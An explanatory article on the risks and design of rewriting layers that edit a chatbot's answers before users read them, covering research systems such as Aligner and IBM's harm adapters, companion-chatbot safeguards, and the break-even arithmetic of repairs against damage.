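# Risks of placing a learned rewriting layer between an AI model and its users

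## What a rewriting layer is and where it sits

A rewriting layer is a second AI model that edits a first model's answers before users read them. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. In the simplest products, the model's answer goes straight to the user. With a rewriting layer, the answer first goes to a second language model, which has instructions to remove harmful passages or simplify the wording, for example. The user sees only the second model's output.

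The upstream model answers the user's question, and the rewriter is the model that edits that answer. The original answer is the upstream model's text before any edit, and the displayed answer is what reaches the user's screen or speaker. The operator is the company or public body that runs the product and chooses its parts.

### From the question to the screen

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it how many of her painkiller tablets she can take. The upstream model, which the chain rents from an AI company, works from the medicine's leaflet. Its original answer correctly includes the sentence "do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours unless a doctor has told you to". Many of the chain's customers find medical prose hard to read, so the chain has placed a rewriter after the upstream model to put answers about medicines into plain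 language. When the rewriter works correctly, the displayed answer reads, "You can take up to 4 tablets in 24 hours. Only take more if a doctor has told you to." Even for a sentence this short, the rewriter has to preserve a number, a unit, a period, an upper limit and an exception.

Kong's *AI Response Transformer Policy* documents this route for a real product. Kong makes gateway software, which sits between a company's applications and the AI models they call. The gateway forwards the user's prompt to the upstream model, takes the answer back, and then sends a new request to a second model. It puts an administrator's standing instructions in the system message, where chat models receive general instructions, and includes the entire body of the upstream response as though a user had typed it. The gateway then replaces the original answer with the second model's output and sends that to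 the application. The rewriter therefore receives the answer but not the user's question. Other designs supply more context. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave their rewriter the user's request, the original answer and a full record of the work that produced it, so that it could explain a name the user had never seen.

Many answers need no editing, so some operators place a gate in front of the rewriter, which is a classifier that decides which answers to send to it. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), at IBM Research and the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a gate they call a router in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*. It classifies each answer as harmless or as one of six classes of harm (profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general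 class). Harmless answers go out unchanged. Any other answer goes to a rewriter trained for that one harm, so an answer with two faults is treated for only one of them.

A single component can also both screen replies and rewrite them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients about their symptoms and leaves diagnosis to a doctor. Before the patient receives a reply, a "guardrail agent" checks it for a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation tailored to that patient. If it finds one, it revises the reply, making at most three attempts because the patient is waiting.

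A chatbot needs the earlier conversation to answer the next question. In tests by Campbell and colleagues, the corrected text went into that history, so at the next turn the upstream model continued from words it did not write. The operator also stores the exchange. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, keeps questions, answers and details of the individual model responses for 12 months, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. GOV.UK Chat has no rewriter, but an operator that uses one must also decide which answer to keep, the original or the rewritten one.

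### Filters, self-revision and question rewriters

Several other components sit close to a rewriter in the pipeline and look much like it on a diagram. Some notation from *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing factual errors in long answers, makes the differences easier to see. A language model *M* takes a question *x* and produces an answer *y*. A critic *C* takes the question and the answer and produces feedback *c*, which may be no more than a verdict of good or bad. A refine model *R* takes all three and produces a new answer:

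*M*(*x*) = *y*,  *C*(*x*, *y*) = *c*,  *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) = *y*<sub>new</sub>

A product has a rewriting layer when a separate model, *R*, rewrites the answers of the main model, *M*. The product may also have a critic, which can serve as the gate that decides which answers go to *R*. Without a critic, every answer goes through *R*.

A filter has a critic but no *R*. GOV.UK Chat, which the government began opening to all users of its app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026), uses such a filter. After the upstream model writes an answer, another model call checks it against a list of rules on matters such as personal data and political rhetoric. According to the developers' manual, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the check can return only that the answer is fine or the numbers of the rules it broke. An answer that breaks a rule does not reach the user. Such a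 filter can withhold a good answer or let a bad one through, and either mistake may be serious, but it cannot show the user a sentence that the upstream model never wrote. A rewriter can, and most of the risks peculiar to rewriters come from this ability.

Vendors do not always distinguish between blocking an answer and rewriting it. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the manual for a toolkit of safety checks, an "output rail" may reject an answer or alter it, for instance by removing sensitive data. Kong's transformer can also cancel a response that fails a compliance check. A word like "guardrail" can refer to either function, so anyone who wants to know whether a product contains a rewriter has to look at what the component may return.

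A model can also revise its own draft, in which case *M*, *C* and *R* are all one model. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, RAIN. The model writes a draft and scores it. If the score falls below a threshold, the model goes back to an earlier point in the text and writes a different continuation, repeating this until a version passes. A separate rewriter has its own training and instructions, and often its own supplier, so it may catch mistakes the upstream model would miss in its own work, but it may also get wrong what the upstream model got right. The IBM design falls between these cases. Its rewriters are adapters, small sets of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that are switched on over the same base model that wrote the answer. The adapters are trained separately, but with one switched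 on, the rewriter still shares nearly all its weights with the upstream model.

Question rewriters change the user's request before it reaches the upstream model. Google (2022) described one already running in its voice assistant that rephrased follow-up questions to include the context they needed to make sense. Kong sells a request transformer, the counterpart of its response transformer, that uses a model to rewrite the user's request. If a question rewriter makes a mistake, the upstream model receives the wrong question, but the answer is still the upstream model's own, and the user may well notice that it does not fit what she asked.

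### The jobs operators give them

Correcting facts is perhaps the most ambitious job for a rewriting layer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documents a correction feature, still in preview, in its Azure cloud service. The operator submits an answer and the source documents that should support it. The service finds unsupported passages and returns a version that agrees with the sources. In one example, it changes a patient's name from Kevin to Jane to match the source. When Microsoft announced the feature in 2024, it said the rewriting happens in real time, once the detector has flagged a passage.

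In another of Microsoft's examples, the original answer gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%". The corrected answer reads "The interest rate is 4.5%." The figure now matches the source, but the correction leaves out the date, which would have been the reader's only hint that the figure might be old. The feature makes an answer agree with a document, and operators are responsible for making sure the document is current. Microsoft advises them to supply recent sources, especially in finance.

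Even a layer meant only to adjust tone can change meaning. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser*, part of a toolkit for building customer-service bots, uses a language model to reword stock replies so that they fit the conversation. It is a borderline case of a rewriting layer because people write the original replies in advance, so there may be no upstream model. Rasa warns that the model will sometimes "slightly alter the meaning" of these fixed, approved replies, and that bulleted lists may lose their structure. To reduce these problems, Rasa suggests lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much a model varies its wording.

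Other products let the customer decide what the rewriting does. Cloud APIM's *HTTP response body modifier* sends a language model whatever a company's backend returns, along with any instruction the company chooses, and replaces the response with the model's output. Its suggested uses include translating, summarising and sanitising. Jiang and colleagues studied simplification, the task in the pharmacy example. Their rewriter turned an AI agent's working jargon into language its user could follow. For example, one original answer mentioned that "read_file" cuts text off at about 8,000 characters, and the rewrite used the phrase "the file-viewing tool" instead of "read_file".

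These jobs allow different amounts of change. A tone rewriter should preserve every claim, and so should a translator, even though it changes every word. A summariser has to drop things, and a fact corrector is meant to change claims. No single test can therefore show whether a rewriter has worked properly. A check that flagged any change of meaning would suit Rasa's product but be useless for Microsoft's. The vendors' manuals describe what customers can switch on, but not how many have done so.

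### Why an operator would add one

The simplest reason to use a rewriting layer is that the upstream model belongs to somebody else. GOV.UK Chat ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the 2025 record, in which DSIT states that GOV.UK does not train the model. Such an operator can change its instructions to the model, the documents it supplies, and what happens to the answer afterwards, but sometimes it can change only the last of these. Jiang and colleagues recommend a rewriter for cases where the operator cannot alter the upstream model's prompt, or where the answer already exists. Kong's transformer accepts answers from any upstream model, so an operator could change suppliers and keep its rewriter. The IBM design lacks this advantage because its adapters need access to the upstream model's weights, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not normally give.

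Where the operator does control the upstream model, retraining it is expensive and can make it worse at other tasks. Campbell and colleagues cite this loss of skill, called the alignment tax, as a possible result of training a model to be safer. In their design, an operator can add or remove a rewriter for one kind of harm, and only the gate needs some retraining.

Rules also vary by place and industry. Campbell and colleagues note that which risks are unacceptable depends on culture, regulation and geopolitics, and one general-purpose model has to serve customers under all of these conditions. The clearest example is medicine, where regulations allow only licensed professionals to give a patient an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. Vedadi and colleagues built their guardrail agent for this reason. Microsoft's service has one setting for medical text and another for all other text,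 and the choice affects both what the service detects and how it makes corrections.

An operator could instead give the upstream model the rules directly. Vedadi and colleagues instructed their interviewing model to give no individual advice, but they judged instructions alone an insufficient safeguard because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. For some purposes, though, instructions provide much of the benefit of a rewriter. Jiang and colleagues got more than half of their rewriter's improvement without a second model, by adding a message to the upstream model that set out what its reply had to contain.

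### What makes it a trusted component

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the safety of the whole system, because nothing after it checks its work. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on the component, whether or not the component deserves trust. A component can become trusted because nobody thought about what comes after it.

A rewriter easily ends up as the last step before the user. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of safety methods, places editing between the model's output and the user's screen and calls this stage "the last line of defense". A rewriter there can catch mistakes made by earlier components, but no later step checks for mistakes it introduces. The upstream model's safety training, the operator's tests of that model and any filter on its output all apply to the original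 answer, which the user does not read. If the pharmacy's rewriter changed four tablets to fourteen, the customer would read fourteen, even though the leaflet and the upstream model's answer were right and a filter between the two models had correctly passed that answer.

The order of the parts therefore matters. If a filter comes after the rewriter, the rewriter no longer has to be trusted to avoid the faults that the filter can detect, but it must still be trusted to avoid all others. A filter for profanity or political opinion would not catch a wrong dose such as "fourteen tablets", so the rewriter would have to be trusted with doses as much as if there were no filter.

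Human review helps only if it happens before the user reads the output. In g-AMIE, a doctor receives the transcript and must approve any diagnosis or plan before it goes to the patient. But the patient has already read the interview replies by the time the doctor sees them, so the guardrail agent is the trusted component for those replies. In about a tenth of the 60 simulated consultations, physicians who rated the transcripts found individual medical advice that the agent had let through.

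The last possible check on the rewriter is the user. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages behind each answer and urges people to check them, and the pharmacy's customer could compare the answer on her screen with the leaflet in the box. Some customers will do this, but many people who ask a chatbot about their tablets are probably asking because they would rather not read the leaflet, so an operator that relies on them to catch the rewriter's mistakes is using an unreliable check.

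## How rewriters are built and what they improve

An operator can make a rewriter by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions, as Kong's customers do. Researchers have also trained models specifically for rewriting. Such a model has to learn both to repair faulty answers and to leave sound ones alone, and the latter is harder than it seems.

### Aligner: learning from corrected answers

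*Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) described a rewriter that later designs have built on. The rewriter is a small language model that reads the user's question and the upstream model's answer, then writes a corrected answer. The Peking University team trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Each training example consists of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The team collected 27,000 questions and had open models of up to 33 billion parameters answer them. Filtering left about 57,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. They left an answer unchanged if it already met the team's written principles. People wrote about 27% of the corrections, first making the answer harmless and then making it helpful as well.

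Training adjusts the rewriter's weights, *φ*, to make this loss as small as possible:

*L*(*φ*) = −E[log *μ*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *y*<sub>o</sub>, *x*)]

Here *x* is the question, *y*<sub>o</sub> the original answer and *y*<sub>c</sub> the corrected one. *μ*<sub>*φ*</sub> is the probability that the rewriter gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original, and E is the average over the training examples. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes very negative as the probability approaches 0. Because of the minus sign, a rewriter that gives a low probability to the corrected answers gets a high loss.

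The upstream model does not appear in this formula, and the paper derives why it can be left out. The chance that a user ends up with a particular corrected answer is a sum over every original answer *y*<sub>k</sub> that the upstream model, *π*, might have written:

*π*′(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *x*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *μ*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *y*<sub>k</sub>, *x*) *π*(*y*<sub>k</sub> | *x*)

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Keeping only the term for the original answer in the training data, and taking logarithms, gives:

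−log *π*′(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *x*) ≤ −log *μ*<sub>*φ*</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *y*<sub>o</sub>, *x*) − log *π*(*y*<sub>o</sub> | *x*)

The last term depends only on the upstream model, so training the rewriter to reduce the term before it lowers an upper bound on the two models' combined loss. The trainers need examples of original answers but not access to the weights of the model that wrote them.

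Before this training, the team ran a warm-up in which the "corrected" answer in each triple was the original, so the model first learned to copy. They tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that the step improved the final rewriter, but they could not determine which proportion was best. After the warm-up, the model only has to learn how a correction differs from the original answer.

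A trained rewriter can vary how much it corrects an answer. Ji and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with correction. Strengthening or weakening this pattern moved the rewriter gradually between copying the original and rewriting most of it. The pattern varied mainly in the rewriter's early layers, which suggests that the rewriter determines how much to change before it determines what to write.

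### What Aligner gained

The team placed Aligner after 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama2-70B-Chat. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains describe an older generation of models. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, and human annotators checked its verdicts. The gain is the number of wins minus the number of losses, as a share of all comparisons. A gain of 20% could come from 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or from 20 wins and 80 draws. The 7-billion-parameter version had these average gains across the 11 models:

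| Test material | Quality judged | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about feelings (E-Dialogue) | Empathy | 82.5% |
| Conversations to summarise (DialogSum) | Reasoning | 55.2% |
| Risky questions (BeaverTails) | Helpfulness | 27.6% |
| Risky questions (BeaverTails) | Harmlessness | 21.2% |
| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | Helpfulness | 16.1% |
| Harmful questions (HarmfulQA) | Harmlessness | 26.4% |
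| Questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA) | Reliability | 4.0% |

The paper gives Aligner's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in its abstract and 21.9% in its discussion of the experiments. The first figure is the average of the empathy and reasoning results, and the second is the average of the two results that the table labels as helpfulness. Both calculations are correct, but readers who see only the abstract will get a figure about three times as large.

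The empathy result raises the larger figure the most, and one example shows why the rewriter won so often. A parent complains that her daughter watched videos after being told not to. The original answer, from the small model Alpaca-7B, is a single sentence telling her to take the tablet away. The rewritten version acknowledges her anger and suggests a conversation and a way for the daughter to earn the tablet back. The smaller figure is closer to what most people mean by helpfulness, but it comes from questions chosen to provoke harmful answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 more ordinary tasks, the average gain was 14.4%.

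The results behind these averages also differed widely between upstream models. On the two helpfulness tests, Claude 2 gained 58.4% and 69.4%, while GPT-4 gained 18.6% and 16.3%. A few results were negative, meaning the rewriter made answers worse more often than better. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in average length after rewriting, so many of the originals were probably short refusals to which the rewriter added some information.

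GPT-4 wrote some of the training corrections and also judged the results, so the rewriter may have learned to produce whatever GPT-4 rates highly. Ji and colleagues also ran a blind comparison with human raters for four of the upstream models, using the 2-billion-parameter rewriter, and the raters' results came within four percentage points of GPT-4's. The gains are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of using GPT-4 as the judge, but the raters compared pairs of answers for general quality and did not check individual facts.

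The team also compared Aligner with self-revision. GPT-4 gained 26.6% in helpfulness when it criticised and revised its own answers, compared with 17.5% from the rewriter. In harmlessness, it gained 15.3% from self-revision and 26.9% from the rewriter. Operators mainly concerned with safety would have had good reason to prefer the rewriter, but those who wanted more helpful answers could have used self-revision instead.

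Aligner waits for the whole original answer before it starts. Lou, Ji and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later tried to shorten that wait with *Stream Aligner*, which corrects one sentence at a time. The upstream model writes a sentence, the rewriter copies or corrects it, and the upstream model continues from that version. A mistake in one line of a calculation can therefore be corrected before the next line depends on it. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct on mathematics problems by 3.5%. A 2-billion-parameter rewriter improved Llama2-70B-Chat by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, but helpfulness declined after a certain number of corrections because the answers became too wordy.

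### A router and six adapters

Aligner uses one model for every kind of fault. The IBM system of September 2026 has a separate adapter for each of the six types of harm it covers, and its router is also an adapter on the same base model.

An adapter of this kind leaves the base model's weights as they are and adds a small correction to them. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

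*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *AB*

where *A* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns. With 4,000 rows and columns and an *r* of 8, *W*<sub>0</sub> holds 16 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 64,000. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so it costs much less than retraining the base model.

Campbell and colleagues built their training examples from three public safety datasets by pairing an unsafe and a safe answer to the same prompt and treating the safe one as the correction. But the safe answer was usually a separate reply rather than an edit of the unsafe one. In an example from HarmfulQA, the unsafe reply begins to explain how to manipulate someone, and its "correction" offers help and asks what the user wants to know. Adapters trained on such pairs learn to replace answers and get little practice in keeping the parts that were fine. Aligner's annotators,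 by contrast, started from the original text. The IBM design relies mainly on the router to leave sound answers alone.

The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and seldom includes anything else. A version built on a model with 2 billion parameters matched or beat general-purpose models with up to 12 billion. However, the labels that counted as correct came from another IBM model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures how well the router agrees with that model. People might have classified some of the answers differently.

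The team had two other language models compare each corrected answer with the original and pick the one that was better with respect to the harm in question. For the general class of harm in BeaverTails, one judge preferred the correction from the 2-billion-parameter model's adapter over the original in 97% of comparisons, and the other did in 96%. When the same base model made the corrections with only a prompt and no special training, both judges preferred them in 96% of comparisons. For the full system, which combined the router and adapters, the figures were 86% and 87%, perhaps because the router sometimes chose the wrong adapter.

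The judges looked only at harm, so a bland reply that ignored the question could win. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters may miss other qualities, such as whether the answer is relevant. Their results are good evidence that a small model can remove harmful content, but weaker evidence for training adapters to do it, since a prompt worked about as well.

The stronger argument for adapters is speed. As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) so it doesn't have to calculate them again. An ordinary adapter changes the weights for the whole conversation, so the system has to process all of it again each time it switches one on. The IBM team used "activated" adapters, which change the weights only for text after a trigger phrase. The router and the rewriter can therefore both reuse the base model's stored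 results for everything before the trigger.

In a test of five-turn conversations on a consumer graphics card, the delay before the first token stayed constant with activated adapters and grew with ordinary ones. The paper also mentions a speed-up of 7 to 20 times, which the team expects from earlier work on activated adapters but did not measure for the complete system.

The speed depends on using the same base model for answering and correcting. An operator could use the adapters to check another model's answers, but could not reuse the stored results. The system also needs access to the base model's weights and corrects only one harm per answer. Campbell and colleagues suggest that future versions could apply several adapters.

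### Rewarding a rewriter for leaving text alone

At Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained a rewriter with an explicit reward for changing nothing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce attempts that score well. If the text was safe, the reward was

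*R*<sub>safe</sub> = 1 for an exact copy, and 0 for anything else.

If the text was unsafe, a second model judged the new version for quality and safety, and the reward was the average of the two scores:

*R*<sub>unsafe</sub> = ½(*J*<sub>quality</sub> + *J*<sub>safety</sub>)

Under the first rule, changing a single comma in a safe passage lowers the reward as much as replacing the whole passage. Before training, the model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, earned an average reward of about 0.1 on safe text, so it copied the passage exactly roughly one time in ten. The reward was still rising after 500 training steps. By the end of training, about 98% of tokens in safe passages overlapped with the original, compared with about 63% in unsafe ones. The passages were 128 tokens long, so two or three tokens per safe passage still didn't match on average.

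Meta's rewriter edits the text that new models learn from, not live answers. The researchers cut web documents into pieces and had the rewriter make the unsafe pieces safe, but left the text before each piece unchanged, so that a new model would learn to steer away from an unsafe beginning. A small model trained from scratch on the rewritten pieces scored 96.7 on safety tests, compared with 85.2 for one trained on the originals. The quality of its writing hardly changed.

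An operator could use the same reward for live answers, although the results might not carry over. The team trained only on passages that a larger model had labelled the same way, safe or unsafe, eight times out of eight. Real answers include borderline cases, and many are far longer than 128 tokens. The exact-copy rule would suit a rewriter that removes harmful passages, but it would be useless for a translator, because it works only where the right output is sometimes the original text.

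### Safeguards for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some of their users are lonely or unwell. Harm can build up over a conversation even when no single sentence would trigger an ordinary filter. Researchers have built several intermediary safeguards for these products, which are easily mistaken for rewriters.

EmoGuard, described in *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), advises an upstream model that plays a character. It reads the conversation after every three turns. One component looks for signs of distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests how the character could respond. A fourth combines their findings into advice for the upstream model, which then writes its next reply in its own style. Nothing edits the reply before the user reads it.

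Tests of EmoGuard used simulated patients, which GPT-4o played from psychological profiles. They talked to two popular Character.AI characters and filled in a standard depression questionnaire before and after each conversation. With EmoGuard, the share of patients whose score worsened by a clinically significant amount fell from 9.4% to zero for one character and from 4.2% to zero for the other.

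These percentages represent few conversations. In the paper's first experiment, each character had 24 conversations with simulated depressed patients, so 4.2% is one conversation. The results also varied considerably without any safeguard. The character that produced the 9.4% had produced 29.2% in the first experiment. EmoGuard may well help, but a change of one or a few cases among simulated patients is weak evidence that it would protect real ones.

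SHIELD, described in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025), is an ordinary language model instructed to look for patterns such as manipulation, excessive attachment and encouragement to withdraw from other people. If it finds one, it adds a warning message to the answer, but it doesn't rewrite the answer or advise the upstream model. The team tested it on 498 artificial conversations of one exchange each, and a co-author, a clinician with experience as a psychotherapist, decided which answers were inappropriate.

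According to the paper, SHIELD reduced the share of concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The clinician judged 64 answers inappropriate, and SHIELD attached a warning to 38 of them. The 5.2% counts only the 26 without a warning, although a user would still have received all 64. SHIELD also put warnings on 22 of the 433 appropriate answers for which it returned a result. With shorter instructions, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more inappropriate answers.

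*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains only a classifier, so it could serve as a gate. To build it, the researchers had language models play users who tried to draw harmful behaviour out of companion characters. They then found the first harmful reply in each conversation that had one. The conversation up to and including the previous reply became a safe example, and the conversation including the harmful reply became an unsafe one. The resulting classifier, CompanionGuard, labels a reply as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm.

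On 857 examples kept out of training, CompanionGuard had an average F1 of 68.3 across the safe class and the 13 harms. The best of the other specialised safety models scored 37.4, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 57.2. CompanionGuard was still poor at recognising some harms, with an F1 of 24 for replies that disregard the user's feelings or needs. Liao and colleagues measured only classification, so their results do not show whether users would be better off.

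The share of their conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven, across ten upstream models. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became harmful, the first reply was acceptable. A rewriter in a companion product would lack the context to recognise much of this harm if it saw only one question and one answer, as Aligner does. Ji and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work.

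### The case for a rewriting layer

The best argument for rewriters is that one small model can improve many large ones. Ji and colleagues trained each version of Aligner once and used it with all 11 upstream models, including three that they could not retrain. An operator with several products could use one rewriter in all of them.

A rewriter saves more training resources as the upstream model gets larger. Ji and colleagues calculate that for an upstream model with 7 billion parameters, two common retraining methods need 1.125 and 2.25 times the resources that Aligner's 7-billion-parameter version needs. For an upstream model with 70 billion parameters, the ratios rise to 11.25 and 22.5, because retraining a larger model takes more resources while the rewriter stays the same size. The estimate covers only training. A rewriter also adds computation and delay to every answer it edits, and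 in a heavily used product these may eventually outweigh the savings in training.

The Aligner experiments compared the original Alpaca-7B followed by Aligner with versions of Alpaca-7B retrained by three standard methods. The combination with Aligner required fewer resources and beat all three retrained models in helpfulness, by 23 to 49 percentage points. In harmlessness, it roughly tied with two of them and beat the third by 22 points.

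Rewriters are also quick to update. Suppose a regulator told the pharmacy chain to add a new warning to every answer about a certain painkiller. The chain could change the rewriter's instructions and test them on stored answers the same day, without changing the upstream model. Trained rewriters may offer some of this flexibility too. When Ji and colleagues prompted Aligner to prioritize empathy, its answers scored better on empathy without further training.

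These advantages matter most to an operator that rents a closed model. A filter would let the operator withhold a bad answer, but would leave the customer without one. With a rewriter, the operator can correct the answer and still send it, using only the text the supplier returns.

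## How capable a rewriter must be

A rewriter saves the most money when it is much smaller than the upstream model. Ji and colleagues argue that a small rewriter can be enough, because improving an existing answer takes less capacity than answering the question. This is true of only some faults, since correcting an answer draws on four separate abilities.

A rewriter needs several abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. If the upstream model in the pharmacy example had wrongly told the customer that she could take fourteen tablets in 24 hours, the rewriter would have to notice that the number was wrong, know the right one, and put it into the sentence without losing the exception for people whose doctor has told them to take more. It also has to leave an answer's content alone when that content is already right.

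### Easy and hard faults

A rewriter can detect an insult or a cold tone from the answer alone. It can remove a rude aside from a paragraph on tax law without knowing any tax law, so a small model can improve the work of a much larger one. A wrong dose is harder to detect, because "You can take up to 14 tablets" reads as smoothly as the correct sentence. To notice the error, the rewriter needs the leaflet or its own knowledge of the drug.

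Flawed arguments may be the hardest thing for a rewriter to fix. The model has to follow the reasoning to find the bad step, then produce reasoning that works. This can take as much skill as answering the question, and a bad draft can make the model do worse than it would have alone. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. When Llama read Mistral's worked solution before solving each problem, its score fell to 67.4%. Reitich did not ask Llama to check the draft, and doing so might have reduced the loss.

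A model can notice a fault and still fail to fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) covers 14 sets of experiments in which models reviewed their own answers or each other's. When a model rejected a wrong answer, its replacement was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time. On one test in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, yet their scores barely improved. One explanation for factual errors, from *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), is that a model that flags a mistake about an obscure fact it never learned has almost no chance of correcting it without a reference.

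Aligner's results fit this pattern. Its gains were largest in empathy and smallest on TruthfulQA, where the rewriter has to know the facts. With GPT-4 as the upstream model, the 2-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions had net losses of 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% on that test. Losses this small could be chance, but none of the three versions made GPT-4 more reliable. The 7-billion-parameter version did improve the much weaker Alpaca-7B, by 11.8%. The paper's text states that this version also improved GPT-4 on all five test sets, but the paper's table contradicts this.

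The same version also reduced the helpfulness of three upstream models on HarmfulQA: Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6%, Llama2-7B-Chat by 5.7% and Vicuna-33B by 1.0%. The smaller and larger Aligners both improved all three models on the same test, so lack of capacity does not explain these losses. An operator therefore has to test a rewriter with the upstream model it will follow, even if it has worked well with others.

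### The break-even fault rate

Whether a rewriting layer reduces faults depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of original answers that are faulty. The repair rate, *s*, is the share of those faulty answers that the rewriter makes sound. The damage rate, *f*, is the share of sound answers that it makes faulty. After rewriting, the faulty answers are the ones it failed to repair plus the ones it damaged:

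fault rate after rewriting = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The layer helps only if it repairs more answers than it damages, so *ps* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranged, this gives the break-even point:

*p* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

Take a rewriter that repairs 60% of faulty answers and damages 2% of sound ones. Its break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. For every 1,000 answers, it would have these effects:

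| Faulty before | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 16 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 60 | 18 | 5.8% |
| 3.2% | 19 | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 20 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 6 | 20 | 2.4% |

A rewriter can therefore become harmful without changing. Suppose the operator moves to a better upstream model and the share of faulty original answers drops from 10% to 2%. The share of faulty displayed answers falls from 5.8% to 2.8%, but it would have fallen to 2% without the rewriter. Anyone who tracks only the displayed answers would see the fall as progress.

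The better the upstream model, the more selective the rewriter has to be. According to *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), if 90% of the original answers are right, the repair rate has to be more than 9 times the damage rate for rewriting to improve accuracy. It has to be more than 19 times the damage rate if 95% are right, and more than 99 times if 99% are right.

Measured rates can fall short of this. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers. The same accounting applies to self-revision as to a separate rewriter. On a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged only 5.4% of its right ones. But because about 89% of its first answers were right, it damaged 159 answers and repaired 122, which lowered its accuracy.

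An operator who looks only at total scores can also miss a lot of damage. In another of Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems, but it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

The formula treats *s* and *f* as fixed, but both can change with the upstream model. A stronger model's remaining faults may be subtler, which would lower the repair rate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model, DeepSeek, answered 94% of questions correctly but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, a lower share than either of the two weaker models did.

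A capable rewriter might also do almost no damage. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical events, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% accuracy on a second attempt without changing any right answer to a wrong one. If the true damage rate were zero, the break-even point would also be zero. But the test had only 35 cases, some of which Claude had got wrong the first time, so a damage rate of several per cent could have gone undetected. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to see about 3,000 sound answers pass through the rewriter undamaged.

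### Severity and gates

So far every fault has counted the same, but removing a clumsy phrase does not make up for changing a dose. Zhang includes a weight, *λ*, for how bad a damaged answer is compared with how good a repair is. With this weight, the break-even point becomes

*p* > *λf* / (*s* + *λf*)

If the operator considers the average damaged answer five times as serious as the average fault repaired, the example rewriter's break-even point rises from 3.2% to about 14%. At a fault rate of 10%, the rewriter would then do more harm than good, even though it would nearly halve the number of faulty answers. The damage can also be less serious than the faults repaired. A rewriter that removes encouragement to self-harm but sometimes leaves an awkward sentence may be worth having even if very few original answers are dangerous.

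Choosing *λ* is difficult because few tests record severity. Zhang's experiments used only a weight of one. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical errors into ten types with the help of clinicians but does not label each error's severity.

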